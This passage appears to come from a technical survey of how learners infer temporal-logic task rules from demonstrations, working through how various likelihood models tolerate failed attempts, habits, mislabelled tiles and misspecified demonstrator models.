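where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{-\beta c}$ over all the routes that obey the constraint $C$, and $\beta$ sets how much the demonstrator cares about the cost. When $\beta$ is zero, this is a Boolean model of a demonstrator who always succeeds.

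Suppose the rug lies across the direct way to the goal. Of the ten routes, the five that cross the rug are 10 metres long and the five that go around it are 12. In a second layout the rug is off to one side, so the five routes that cross it are 12 metres long and the five that miss it are 10. The demonstrator avoids the rug in both layouts. The table shows how much avoiding it multiplies the odds of an avoidance rule over no rule.

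| Model | Rug in the way | Rug to one side |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean ($\beta = 0$) | 2 | 2 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ per metre | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| $\beta = 1$ per metre | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| $\beta = 2$ per metre | 56 | 1.02 |

The Boolean model gives the same result in both layouts because half the routes cross the rug in each. When the model includes a cost, avoiding the rug is strong evidence only if crossing it would have had a lower cost. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten detours multiply the odds by about 500,000, compared with 1,024 in the Boolean model.

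The cost of the demonstrated route cancels when a learner compares constraints, as *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* also shows. A 14-metre detour therefore supports the rule exactly as much as a 12-metre one, and no route is too inefficient for the model to use. The evidence comes from the lower-cost routes that the rule would exclude. The learner still has to be given the cost and $\beta$. In one test in the 2019 paper, the reward comes from recordings of people walking through an empty space, and the learner must then detect a new obstacle from later recordings.

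That likelihood assumes that every move has its intended effect. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends it to uncertain dynamics by replacing $Z$ with a soft value computed from the starting state, much as in the causal model. The method still rules out any constraint that a demonstration violates.

Neither paper deals with rules that need memory, such as drying off before recharging. Rational Inverse Reasoning, the 2025 method by Zandonati and colleagues, covers rules about order and accounts for cost, but it too does not allow for failed demonstrations. The 2026 learner by Fahim and colleagues tolerates faulty data but ignores cost.

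A small change to the 2018 model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would allow for both inefficiency and failure. Their closed form compares the demonstrator with a random mover. One could instead compare the demonstrator with someone who prefers cheap routes but doesn't know the task. Let $r_\beta(\xi)$ be the probability that this person takes route $\xi$, proportional to $r(\xi)\,e^{-\beta c(\xi)}$, and let $q_\beta$ be the probability that they satisfy the formula by accident. Then

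$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi, p) = r_\beta(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q_\beta & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\[4pt] (1-p)/(1-q_\beta) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

When the rug is in the way and $\beta = 1$, a person who doesn't know the rule avoids the rug about 12 percent of the time. With a success rate of 0.9, each detour multiplies the odds of the rule by 7.5, and each drive across the rug divides them by 8.8. If moves can misfire, this model has the same flaw as the original, whose demonstrator can in effect foresee slips.

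## How many failed demonstrations each model tolerates

A learner that allows for failure has to decide when the failures mean that a rule isn't part of the task. Suppose all $n$ demonstrations satisfy the rest of the task, but $v$ of them break one rule. Does the most probable formula still include that rule?

None of the papers on these models calculates how many failed demonstrations each model tolerates, but the number follows from the models' likelihoods. Leaving priors aside at first, one compares the likelihood of all the demonstrations with the rule and without it. The arithmetic is simplest in bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

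### Counting clauses

In the complexity-based likelihood of Shah and colleagues, a demonstration has weight $2^k$ if it satisfies a formula with $k$ clauses and $\varepsilon$ if it doesn't. Write $\varepsilon$ as $2^{-L}$, so that $L$ is the penalty for a violation in bits. Without the extra rule, the demonstrations score $kn$ bits. With it, they score $(k+1)(n-v) - Lv$. The second number is larger when

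$$\frac{v}{n} < \frac{1}{k+1+L}$$

Each success adds one bit in favour of the rule, and each violation subtracts $k+L$ bits, because the demonstration loses its credit for the $k$ clauses it did satisfy and also receives a penalty of $L$ bits. Rules in tasks with more clauses are therefore rejected after fewer failures. With a penalty of 4 bits, a rule added to two others is kept only if fewer than 14 percent of the demonstrations break it, and a rule added to twelve others only if fewer than 6 percent do.

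Failures also add up across rules. In a task with twelve rules, 20 demonstrations and the same penalty of 4 bits, one attempt that breaks all twelve rules counts as a single failure, so the best formula keeps them all. If twelve attempts each break a different rule, the best formula drops four rules, and dropping any four works equally well. Each dropped rule was broken only once, and the formula would have kept it if the demonstrators had broken no other rule.

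In the table-setting data, the clause "fork before spoon" held in 67 of 71 demonstrations, and the true formula has twelve clauses. By the inequality, the clause stays if $L$ is below 4.75 bits, or equivalently if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.037.

### What value did ε have?

The most probable formula did include the fork clause, so one would expect Shah and colleagues to have used a penalty below 4.75 bits. The formula they print for $\varepsilon$ doesn't give one:

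$$\varepsilon = 4 \times \log 2 \times \big(|T| + |\Omega| + 0.5\,|\Omega|(|\Omega|-1)\big)$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of candidate conditions and $|\Omega|$ is the number of candidate subtasks, so the bracketed expression is the number of clauses in the longest possible formula. The table-setting task has one condition and eight subtasks, which gives 37 clauses. The resulting $\varepsilon$ is 102.6, which can't be the small probability that the likelihood requires.

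The most likely explanation is that 102.6 is a penalty on the logarithm of the likelihood. Shah and colleagues wanted one violation to cancel four successes, which fits this explanation. A demonstration that satisfies a 37-clause formula contributes 37 bits, so four contribute 148 bits, or 102.6 in natural-logarithm units. But with a penalty of 148 bits, a rule added to twelve others is kept only if fewer than one demonstration in 161 breaks it. The four violations would then have lowered the fork clause's score by 644 bits against a gain of 71, and the clause couldn't have appeared in the most probable formula.

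Perhaps the software used 102.6 itself as the weight of a violating demonstration. Under the twelve-clause formula, a satisfying demonstration has weight 4,096, so it would still outweigh a violating one, and the fork clause would survive until 16 percent of the demonstrations broke it. But under formulas with six clauses or fewer, a violating demonstration would get more weight than a satisfying one. Shah and colleagues also ran the complexity-independent likelihood, and they report using the same settings throughout. That likelihood gives a satisfying demonstration probability $1-\varepsilon$, which would be negative if $\varepsilon$ were 102.6.

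They may also have meant that one violation of a clause should cancel four successes of it. Each violation would then subtract 4 bits in total, and the model would keep the clause until a fifth of the demonstrations violated it. A twelve-clause task would need an $\varepsilon$ of 256 for this.

The three published versions don't settle the matter. The 2018 paper and the 2023 journal version, both by Shah and colleagues, give the same formula and the same reason for it. A NIPS reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper remarked that it didn't show explicitly how its ratio of likelihoods enters Bayes' theorem, a step where the value of $\varepsilon$ would have mattered. Shah's project page, *Bayesian Specification Inference*, lists publications but no code, and there seems to be none publicly available elsewhere.

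Including the priors makes the puzzle worse. Under the printed settings, the formula with the fork clause is ten times less probable than the one without it under the tree prior (3.3 bits), but only 2.6 times less probable under the several-chains prior (1.4 bits). The fork clause therefore beats the true formula if $L$ is below 3.9 under the tree prior, or below 4.4 under the several-chains prior. Any penalty low enough for the clause to win under the tree prior is also low enough under the several-chains prior. But the clause appeared with the tree prior, while the 2018 paper reports that the several-chains prior always identified the true formula. No value of $\varepsilon$ produces both results, so the random walk probably hadn't converged in at least one of them. The later claim that the true formula was always among the five most probable is easier to accept. It would fit a penalty of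 roughly 2 to 4 bits, but none of the readings above gives a penalty in that range.

### When satisfying a rule earns nothing

Under the complexity-independent likelihood, adding a rule can't make the demonstrations more probable, and each violation multiplies the likelihood by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one violation lowers the likelihood by a factor of 99, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

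The rule can survive a violation only through the prior, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of each condition or subtask. Those odds outweigh one violation only if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.2, which means assuming that more than a fifth of all demonstrations fail. Methods that give a violated formula zero likelihood, such as the one by Zandonati and colleagues, are stricter because they reject a rule after a single violation, whatever the prior.

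### Maximum entropy and the rest of the task

The 2018 maximum-entropy model uses the chance rate instead of a count of clauses. Let the rest of the task have chance rate $q$, and suppose that the extra rule halves it, as a coin toss would. If the learner assumes a success rate $p$ in advance, the rule survives when

$$\frac{v}{n} < \frac{1}{1 + \log_2\frac{1}{q} + \log_2\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

leaving out a term that is negligible for small $q$. This is the earlier inequality with $\log_2(1/q)$ in place of $k$ and the log odds of success in place of $L$. The correspondence gives $\varepsilon$ a meaning, since it is about $(1-p)/p$, the odds that the demonstrator fails. A penalty of 4.75 bits corresponds to a success rate of 96 percent. A penalty of 148 bits corresponds to somebody who fails once in about $10^{44}$ attempts, and a weight of 102.6 to somebody who succeeds less than 1 percent of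 the time.

The version Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used in their experiment estimates each formula's success rate from the data. Here are its natural-log scores for 4 violations in 71.

| Chance rate of the rest of the task | Score without the rule | Score with the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 327.0 | 339.6 | Rule kept |
| 0.0001 | 653.9 | 648.1 | Rule dropped |

The demonstrations are the same in both rows. The difference comes from three amounts that make up the change in score:

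- The 67 successes each double in likelihood, which adds 46.4.
- The fitted success rate falls from 100 percent to 94 percent, which takes away 15.4.
- The four failures each lose the factor $1/q$ that they earned for doing the rest of the task. This takes away 18.4 when the chance rate is 0.01 and 36.8 when it is 0.0001.

The third amount arises because the model treats failed attempts as random moves. These four demonstrators did everything except follow one rule, which random moves would achieve only once in 10,000 attempts. If the rule is real, the model has to treat four nearly perfect attempts as flukes, whereas without the rule they are ordinary successes. So the more of a hard task a demonstrator gets right, the more their one mistake counts as evidence against the rule they broke.

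For a rule that halves the chance rate, the break-even share of violations is 11.5 percent when the rest of the task has a chance rate of 0.1, 7.9 percent at 0.01, 6.1 percent at 0.001 and 5.0 percent at 0.0001. At 0.01, the learner needs at least 13 demonstrations to keep such a rule despite one violation. With only five, as in the 2018 experiment, it keeps a rule despite one violation only if the rule cuts the chance rate about sixfold or more.

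Most rules don't halve the chance rate. If a rule lowers it by $b$ bits, $b$ replaces the numerator of the last inequality and the 1 in its denominator. Take a task with a chance rate of 1 in 4,096 and an assumed success rate of 0.9. A rule that random moves obey 1 percent of the time is kept until 30 percent of the demonstrations break it. A rule that random moves obey 95 percent of the time, such as avoiding one small hazard in a large room, is dropped once more than about one demonstration in 200 breaks it. This is a problem for safety rules, which are often easy to obey but also easy to break once by accident. The clause-counting likelihood is cruder, but it gives both rules the same tolerance and so tolerates more violations of the hazard rule.

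### Whose fault was it?

The causal model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia has no single break-even rate, because it depends on the demonstrator's moves as well as the outcome.

Suppose the only candidate tasks are "avoid lava" and "true", and the robot chooses once between two routes. On the careful route, wind blows it onto lava one time in 32. On the careless route, it touches lava half the time. If the task is "true", which sets no rule about lava, the modelled demonstrator takes each route half the time. With a rationality coefficient of 4.7, a demonstrator who wants to avoid lava takes the careful route 90 percent of the time and avoids lava 92 percent of the time.

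A careful choice multiplies the odds of the lava rule by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, even if the wind then blows the robot onto lava. A careless choice divides the odds by 5, even if the robot avoids the lava. The odds rise overall as long as fewer than 27 percent of the choices are careless, however many attempts end in lava. In the 2018 model with the same success rate, a careful attempt that ended in lava would divide the odds by 3.4.

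In longer tasks, a failure can do more damage to the inference if it happens early. Once the robot has touched lava, it can no longer satisfy "avoid lava and recharge", so the model predicts random moves from then on. But people who make a mistake often carry on with the task. Suppose that wind blows the robot onto lava on the second of ten moves, and the operator then steers it to a yellow tile in eight moves, each of which would have probability 0.9 if the demonstrator only wanted to recharge. Under the formula with the lava rule, each has probability 1/4. The eight moves therefore favour the formula without the rule by $3.6^8$, or about 28,000 to 1, even though wind caused the failure.

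If the wind had blown the robot onto lava on the last move, there would have been no later moves to explain. So the causal model fully discounts bad luck only when the attempt ends with the accident or the demonstrator then gives up. The violation cost used by Kasenberg and Scheutz avoids this problem, because only the step on lava adds to the cost.

### The models side by side

The table applies each model to the same case. Without the extra rule, the task has twelve clauses or, equivalently, a chance rate of 1 in 4,096, and every demonstration satisfies it. Adding the rule halves the chance rate. The comparison omits the priors.

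| Model | The rule survives if the share of demonstrations that break it is below | 4 violations in 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause counting, printed $\varepsilon$ read as a log penalty (148 bits) | 0.6% | Dropped |
| Clause counting, printed $\varepsilon$ used as the weight (102.6) | 16% | Kept |
| Clause counting, one violation cancels four successes of the clause | 20% | Kept |
| Complexity-independent | 0%, unless the prior favours the rule | Dropped |
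| Maximum entropy, success rate assumed to be 0.9 | 6.2% | Kept |
| Maximum entropy, success rate fitted to the data | 5.4% | Dropped |
| Causal entropy | Depends on the moves and on when the failure happens | Depends |
| Methods that assume every demonstration succeeds | 0% | Dropped |

The two maximum-entropy rows fall on either side of 4 failures in 71 demonstrations (5.6 percent) because one fits the success rate and the other assumes it is 0.9. Fitting the rate favors the formula without the rule. All 71 demonstrations satisfy that formula, so its fitted rate is 100 percent. With the rule, the fitted rate is 94 percent, so the formula's probability is spread over successes and failures. With an assumed rate of 0.9, both formulas give some probability to failures, so the formula without the rule loses its advantage.

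### Rules and habits pass the same test

A learner tolerates failure because each demonstration that satisfies a rule raises the rule's odds, so many successes can outweigh a few violations. Demonstrations that follow a habit raise its odds in the same way. Under the maximum-entropy model with a success rate of 0.9, the break-even rate is 6.2 percent, so the learner still accepts a real rule that is broken in 5 percent of the demonstrations. It also accepts as a rule any habit that the demonstrators keep up 95 percent of the time, provided that the habit halves the chance rate.

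If the people setting the table had mistakenly put the small plate down before the dinner plate four times, this real rule would have had the same record as the fork habit, 67 successes and 4 violations. No choice of $\varepsilon$ or success rate could then make the likelihood keep one and drop the other. A larger penalty would remove both, and a smaller one would keep both. If nobody had ever broken either of them, the size of the penalty would make no difference. The complexity-independent likelihood adopts no habits because it learns nothing from successes, so it can't infer a real rule from them either.

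The size of the penalty should reflect how much the learner trusts the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues assume that all of theirs are acceptable. If that is certain, one demonstration with the spoon first proves that the task doesn't require the fork first, and a very large penalty is correct. A small penalty makes sense when some demonstrations may be unmarked failures.

In the extended model, a labelled failure counts against any formula that accepts it. With a penalty of 4 bits in the twelve-clause task, four unlabelled violations in 71 demonstrations leave the extra rule ahead by only 3 bits, since each takes away 16. If the same four attempts are labelled as failures, each adds 4 bits in favour of the rule, and its lead is 83 bits. The four labels add 80 bits to the lead, more than the other 67 demonstrations contribute together, because they show that breaking the rule was the mistake.

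### Missing experiments

No published experiment appears to have gradually raised the share of unlabelled failures to find when each likelihood no longer yields the correct formula. The tests of the causal model included only one failed attempt each. In the factory-robot test by Puranic and colleagues, the share of failed demonstrations was fixed at half, and the test didn't infer a formula. One NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper by Shah and colleagues objected that the method needs teachers who give high-quality demonstrations, and the paper had no experiment with failures to address this objection.

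The closest test of this tolerance is one that Shah and colleagues added to the air-mission experiments in 2023. They trained their Bayesian model and a transformer, a type of neural network, first on both successful and failed missions, then on successful missions alone. With both, the transformer did better than the Bayesian model on two of the three objectives. With successes alone, the transformer classified every mission as a success, while the Bayesian model still learned formulas that could reject some missions. But every failure in the training data was labeled, so the test doesn't measure how many unlabeled failures the Bayesian model can tolerate.

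A suitable experiment would be easy to run and would also narrow down the value of $\varepsilon$. In the third synthetic task, where the agent may visit five waypoints in any order, one could program the agent to skip a particular waypoint in 5 of 50 attempts. If the printed $\varepsilon$ is a log penalty, the penalty is 80 bits in this task, and the most probable formula should omit the rule to visit that waypoint. If the software used $\varepsilon$ as a weight, the formula should keep the rule until nearly a quarter of the attempts skip the waypoint.

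## Demonstrators whose errors are systematic

Unlabelled failures are easiest to tolerate when they vary from one attempt to the next. The models assume this variation when they multiply the probabilities of the demonstrations together, treating each demonstration as a separate draw from the same process. Shah and colleagues call it "reasonable to assume that the demonstrations are independent", and the maximum-entropy models also assume independence.

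If the assumed demonstration process is wrong, then as independent demonstrations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidate formula whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to the demonstrator's actual behavior, a standard result in statistics. If that candidate is the true formula, more data still helps. If it is another formula, more data tends to strengthen the posterior's preference for it over the true one.

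### A wrong belief about the wind

Suppose a robot can reach a recharge tile by two routes. The short route runs beside lava, and wind blows the robot onto the lava half the time, though the robot always reaches the tile and recharges. The long route never touches lava, but the robot runs out of time in a quarter of attempts. The operator wants the robot to recharge without touching lava and wrongly believes there is no wind.

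| Route | Real chance of recharging | Real chance of recharging without touching lava | Operator's belief about the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Long | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Under the causal-entropy model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, with a rationality coefficient of 10, an operator with this belief takes the short route 92 percent of the time, and so does an operator who understands the wind and only wants to recharge. The two behave identically, so no number of demonstrations on this board can tell them apart.

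If a learner is given the real wind and the operator is modeled as knowing it too, the learner infers that the operator doesn't mind lava. Each choice of the short route multiplies the odds of "recharge" over the true task by 12, and ten demonstrations typically raise those odds to more than a billion to one. The causal model allows for bad luck, but this doesn't help because the choice of route itself looks careless. The models that score only outcomes also drop the lava rule, since nearly half of the attempts touch lava.

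If the learner knew what the operator believed, the two tasks would be equally well supported, because an operator who sees no danger on the short route reveals nothing about lava by taking it. Demonstrations on a board where the operator does see the danger would distinguish the tasks.

### One habit, sixty demonstrations

A shared habit produces a formula that is too strict, such as the rule that the fork must go down before the spoon, and repetition by the same people makes the error worse. Suppose six people each set a table ten times, and each person chose the order of two pieces by a coin toss before the first setting and kept to it. If all six chose the same order, their demonstrations are 64 times as probable under a rule requiring that order as under coincidence. The clause-counting likelihood gives a ratio of $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion. Ten more demonstrations from each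 person would square that number, although the correct ratio would still be 64.

The maximum-entropy models make a similar mistake, because they predict that a demonstrator with two equally good routes will choose each with probability one half on every attempt. Recruiting more demonstrators helps if their habits are independent. If they all learned the same custom, the learner has to ask whether the other route is acceptable, because more demonstrators add no information.

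### A success rate of 0.9 for someone who succeeds half the time

Suppose a user of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' 2018 maximum-entropy model fixes the success rate at 0.9, and the task is again to recharge without touching lava. Random moves satisfy the full task 1 percent of the time and the looser formula "recharge" 25 percent of the time. The demonstrator always recharges but touches lava in half the attempts.

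Under the full task, a success scores $\ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.50$ and a failure scores $\ln(0.1/0.99) = -2.29$, for an average of 1.10 per attempt. Every attempt satisfies "recharge", so every attempt scores $\ln(0.9/0.25) = 1.28$ under that task.

| Formula | Average score, rate fixed at 0.9 | Average score, rate fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge without touching lava (true task) | 1.10 | 1.61 |
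| Recharge | 1.28 | 1.39 |

With the fixed rate, the learner favors the wrong formula over the true task by 35 to 1 after 20 demonstrations and by 50 million to 1 after 100. With fitted rates of 0.5 and 1, it favors the true task by 96 to 1 after 20 and by 8 billion to 1 after 100. Any fixed rate below 0.86 gives the right answer, so the learner could tolerate a large error in the assumed rate, but not one this large.

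The same record could come from somebody whose only task is to recharge and who avoids lava half the time for another reason, such as preferring the other side of the board. A learner that fits the rate would then choose the wrong formula with the same confidence. Whether the learner infers a clumsy person with a strict task or a capable person with a loose one depends on what it assumes about competence.

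A fixed rationality coefficient has a similar effect in the causal model. In the earlier example, wind pushes the robot onto lava one time in 32 on the careful route, and the careless route touches lava half the time. Somebody who wants to avoid lava but takes the careless route in a fifth of the attempts has a coefficient of about 3. The learner keeps the lava rule if it assumes any positive coefficient below 7, although assuming too low a coefficient weakens the evidence for the rule. Above 7, the learner drops the rule because the same demonstrations now count as evidence against it.

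### A tile with the wrong label

All of these learners assume the labelling function is correct. Suppose it labels one harmless tile red, perhaps because of a reflection, and the demonstrator crosses that tile on every attempt. Every recorded attempt then breaks the lava rule, even though the demonstrator never touches lava.

With the chance rates above and a fixed success rate of 0.9, each demonstration multiplies the odds of "recharge" over the true task by 36. If the success rate is fitted instead, the true task gets zero probability, because its observed success rate of zero is below its chance rate and so fails the 2018 model's better-than-random test.

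The opposite error, reading a lava tile as white, adds rules to the inferred task. The demonstrator keeps walking around a tile recorded as white, and if the detour crosses a brown tile, "visit brown" starts to look like part of the task. In both cases, more demonstrations on the same board strengthen the mistaken inference. Moving the tiles would expose the error, because the reflection would then fall on a different part of the route. Occasional random misreadings do much less harm, because they act like the scattered failures that each model can tolerate up to its break-even rate.

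The method of Fahim and colleagues allows a few wrong readings in each trace. If it allowed one error per trace, it would keep the lava rule here, but it would also allow one real contact with lava in every attempt.

### What reward learning has established

Researchers who infer reward functions have studied wrong demonstrator models more closely than those who infer temporal logic tasks. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner with unlimited data. The learner infers a reward that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if its model of the demonstrator were right. If the inferred reward is still wrong, more data won't correct it.

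The assumption of an optimal demonstrator provably tolerates no deviation. The Boltzmann model still recovers a reward with the right optimal behaviour whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But if the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong temperature (its rationality coefficient), and the causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy.

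A wrong temperature is harmless when the learner can rescale the reward to compensate, because doubling both the temperature and the reward leaves the demonstrator's predicted behavior unchanged. A formula learner can't do this, since a formula's reward is fixed at 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a wrong temperature can change which formula it selects. Fitting the temperature separately for each formula lets the learner compensate again.

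The results on dynamics look more alarming. Suppose a learner believes a robot slips one time in 32. Adding 31 to the reward when the robot slips and subtracting 1 when it doesn't leaves the average unchanged, so the learner can't tell the altered reward from the original. If the robot really slips one time in 16, the alteration adds 1 on average, and multiplying both numbers by a thousand makes it add a thousand. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. They prove that any error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they describe as very large.

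This doesn't carry over directly to Boolean tasks, because no formula can assign a reward of 31 to a slip. Over a fixed number of steps, the chance that a given policy satisfies a formula changes smoothly with the transition probabilities. With a finite list of candidates and a finite coefficient, a small enough error in the dynamics therefore can't change which candidate ranks first unless two are already tied, but a large error can. In the wind example, the wind strikes the short route half the time, and the true task ranks first as long as the operator believes it strikes more than a quarter of the time.

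Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The proof uses a demonstrator who departs from the model only at the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

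Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the real and assumed demonstrators, so a better model of the person gives a tighter bound on the error. The paper also gives a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

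In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the demonstrators underestimated how often the robot strays, cared too much about the near future, or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model approached the players' behaviour. But the intermediate models were mixtures of a near-optimal player and an imitation of the real ones, so every step moved directly towards the real players' behaviour. Somebody improving a model of human behaviour has no guarantee that each change will do the same.

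Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. The bound has no direct meaning for a list of formulas, because a list has no parameters to vary smoothly. The error is zero until another formula scores higher than the true one, as happens in the worked case when the assumed success rate passes 0.86. The bound could be more relevant to a threshold inside an STL formula, though someone would have to check that the likelihood meets the condition.

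In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared a learner that knew the demonstrator's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality, on randomly generated problems and a simulated driving task. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference much more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a person who plans only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a farther one is beyond that range. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A formula learner could similarly miss the drying rule if the brown tile is more than four steps away, because a short-sighted operator would recharge while wet.

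One response is to learn the person's biases along with the task. Skalse and Abate cite *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) for the result that this is impossible from a single data set, even if the learner prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model. Boolean tasks have a small version of this problem, because a formula and its negation can fit the demonstrations equally well. The 2018 model breaks the tie by assuming that the demonstrator does better than chance, which the data can't establish. Formula learners mostly avoid the general problem by fixing the form of the demonstrator model and fitting at most one parameter, so they can capture a person's overall competence but not a false belief about the wind.

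### Limiting the damage

One defense of these models is that they consider only a short list of formulas. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove the pairs on which their negative results depend. For example, if only a single transition can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. They add that the restricted set has to include the true reward. The evidence for formulas is mainly the smoothness argument above, which is mathematical and covers only small errors. The experiment with six demonstrations adds little, since none of its candidates contained a wrong rule. If the list omits the true formula, as the template of Shah and colleagues omits the drying rule, the model will always infer a wrong one.

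Fitting the success rate has somewhat better support. The arithmetic of the worked case supports it, and the true recharge task moved from second place to first when Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia switched from a fixed rate to fitted ones, though other details of the experiment may also have changed. But in tests of DISS, the automaton search, the method of setting the coefficient made little difference.

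Fitting the coefficient can't compensate for an operator's false belief about the dynamics. In the wind example, the operator achieves the true task about 52 percent of the time, while choosing between the routes at random would achieve it 62.5 percent of the time. Matching the 52 percent rate takes a coefficient of −10, which models an operator who is trying to fail. With this coefficient the true task ties with "recharge", and if the learner requires a positive coefficient, the true task ranks below "recharge".

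The learner can also keep the whole posterior instead of only the most probable formula. The best evidence that this helps comes from the table-setting robot, which made far fewer ordering errors when it acted on the posterior than when it followed the top formula alone.

This protection weakens as data accumulates. In the worked case, with the rate fixed at 0.9 and equal priors on the two formulas, the posterior probability of the true task is about 3 percent after 20 demonstrations and about 2 in 100 million after 100. A robot acting on the posterior would ignore the lava rule by then.

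A learner can slow the decline by raising the likelihood to a power below one, as Topper and colleagues do with reward machines, so that each demonstration counts as a fraction of one. For the six people who set the table ten times each, a power of one tenth would reduce the odds from $2^{60}$ to the correct 64. In the worked case, the same power would leave the true task with 15 percent of the probability after 100 demonstrations, and the wrong formula would still be more probable. The learner would also lose most of the benefit of a well-specified model. With fitted rates, the true task's lead of 8 billion to 1 would shrink to about 10 to 1.
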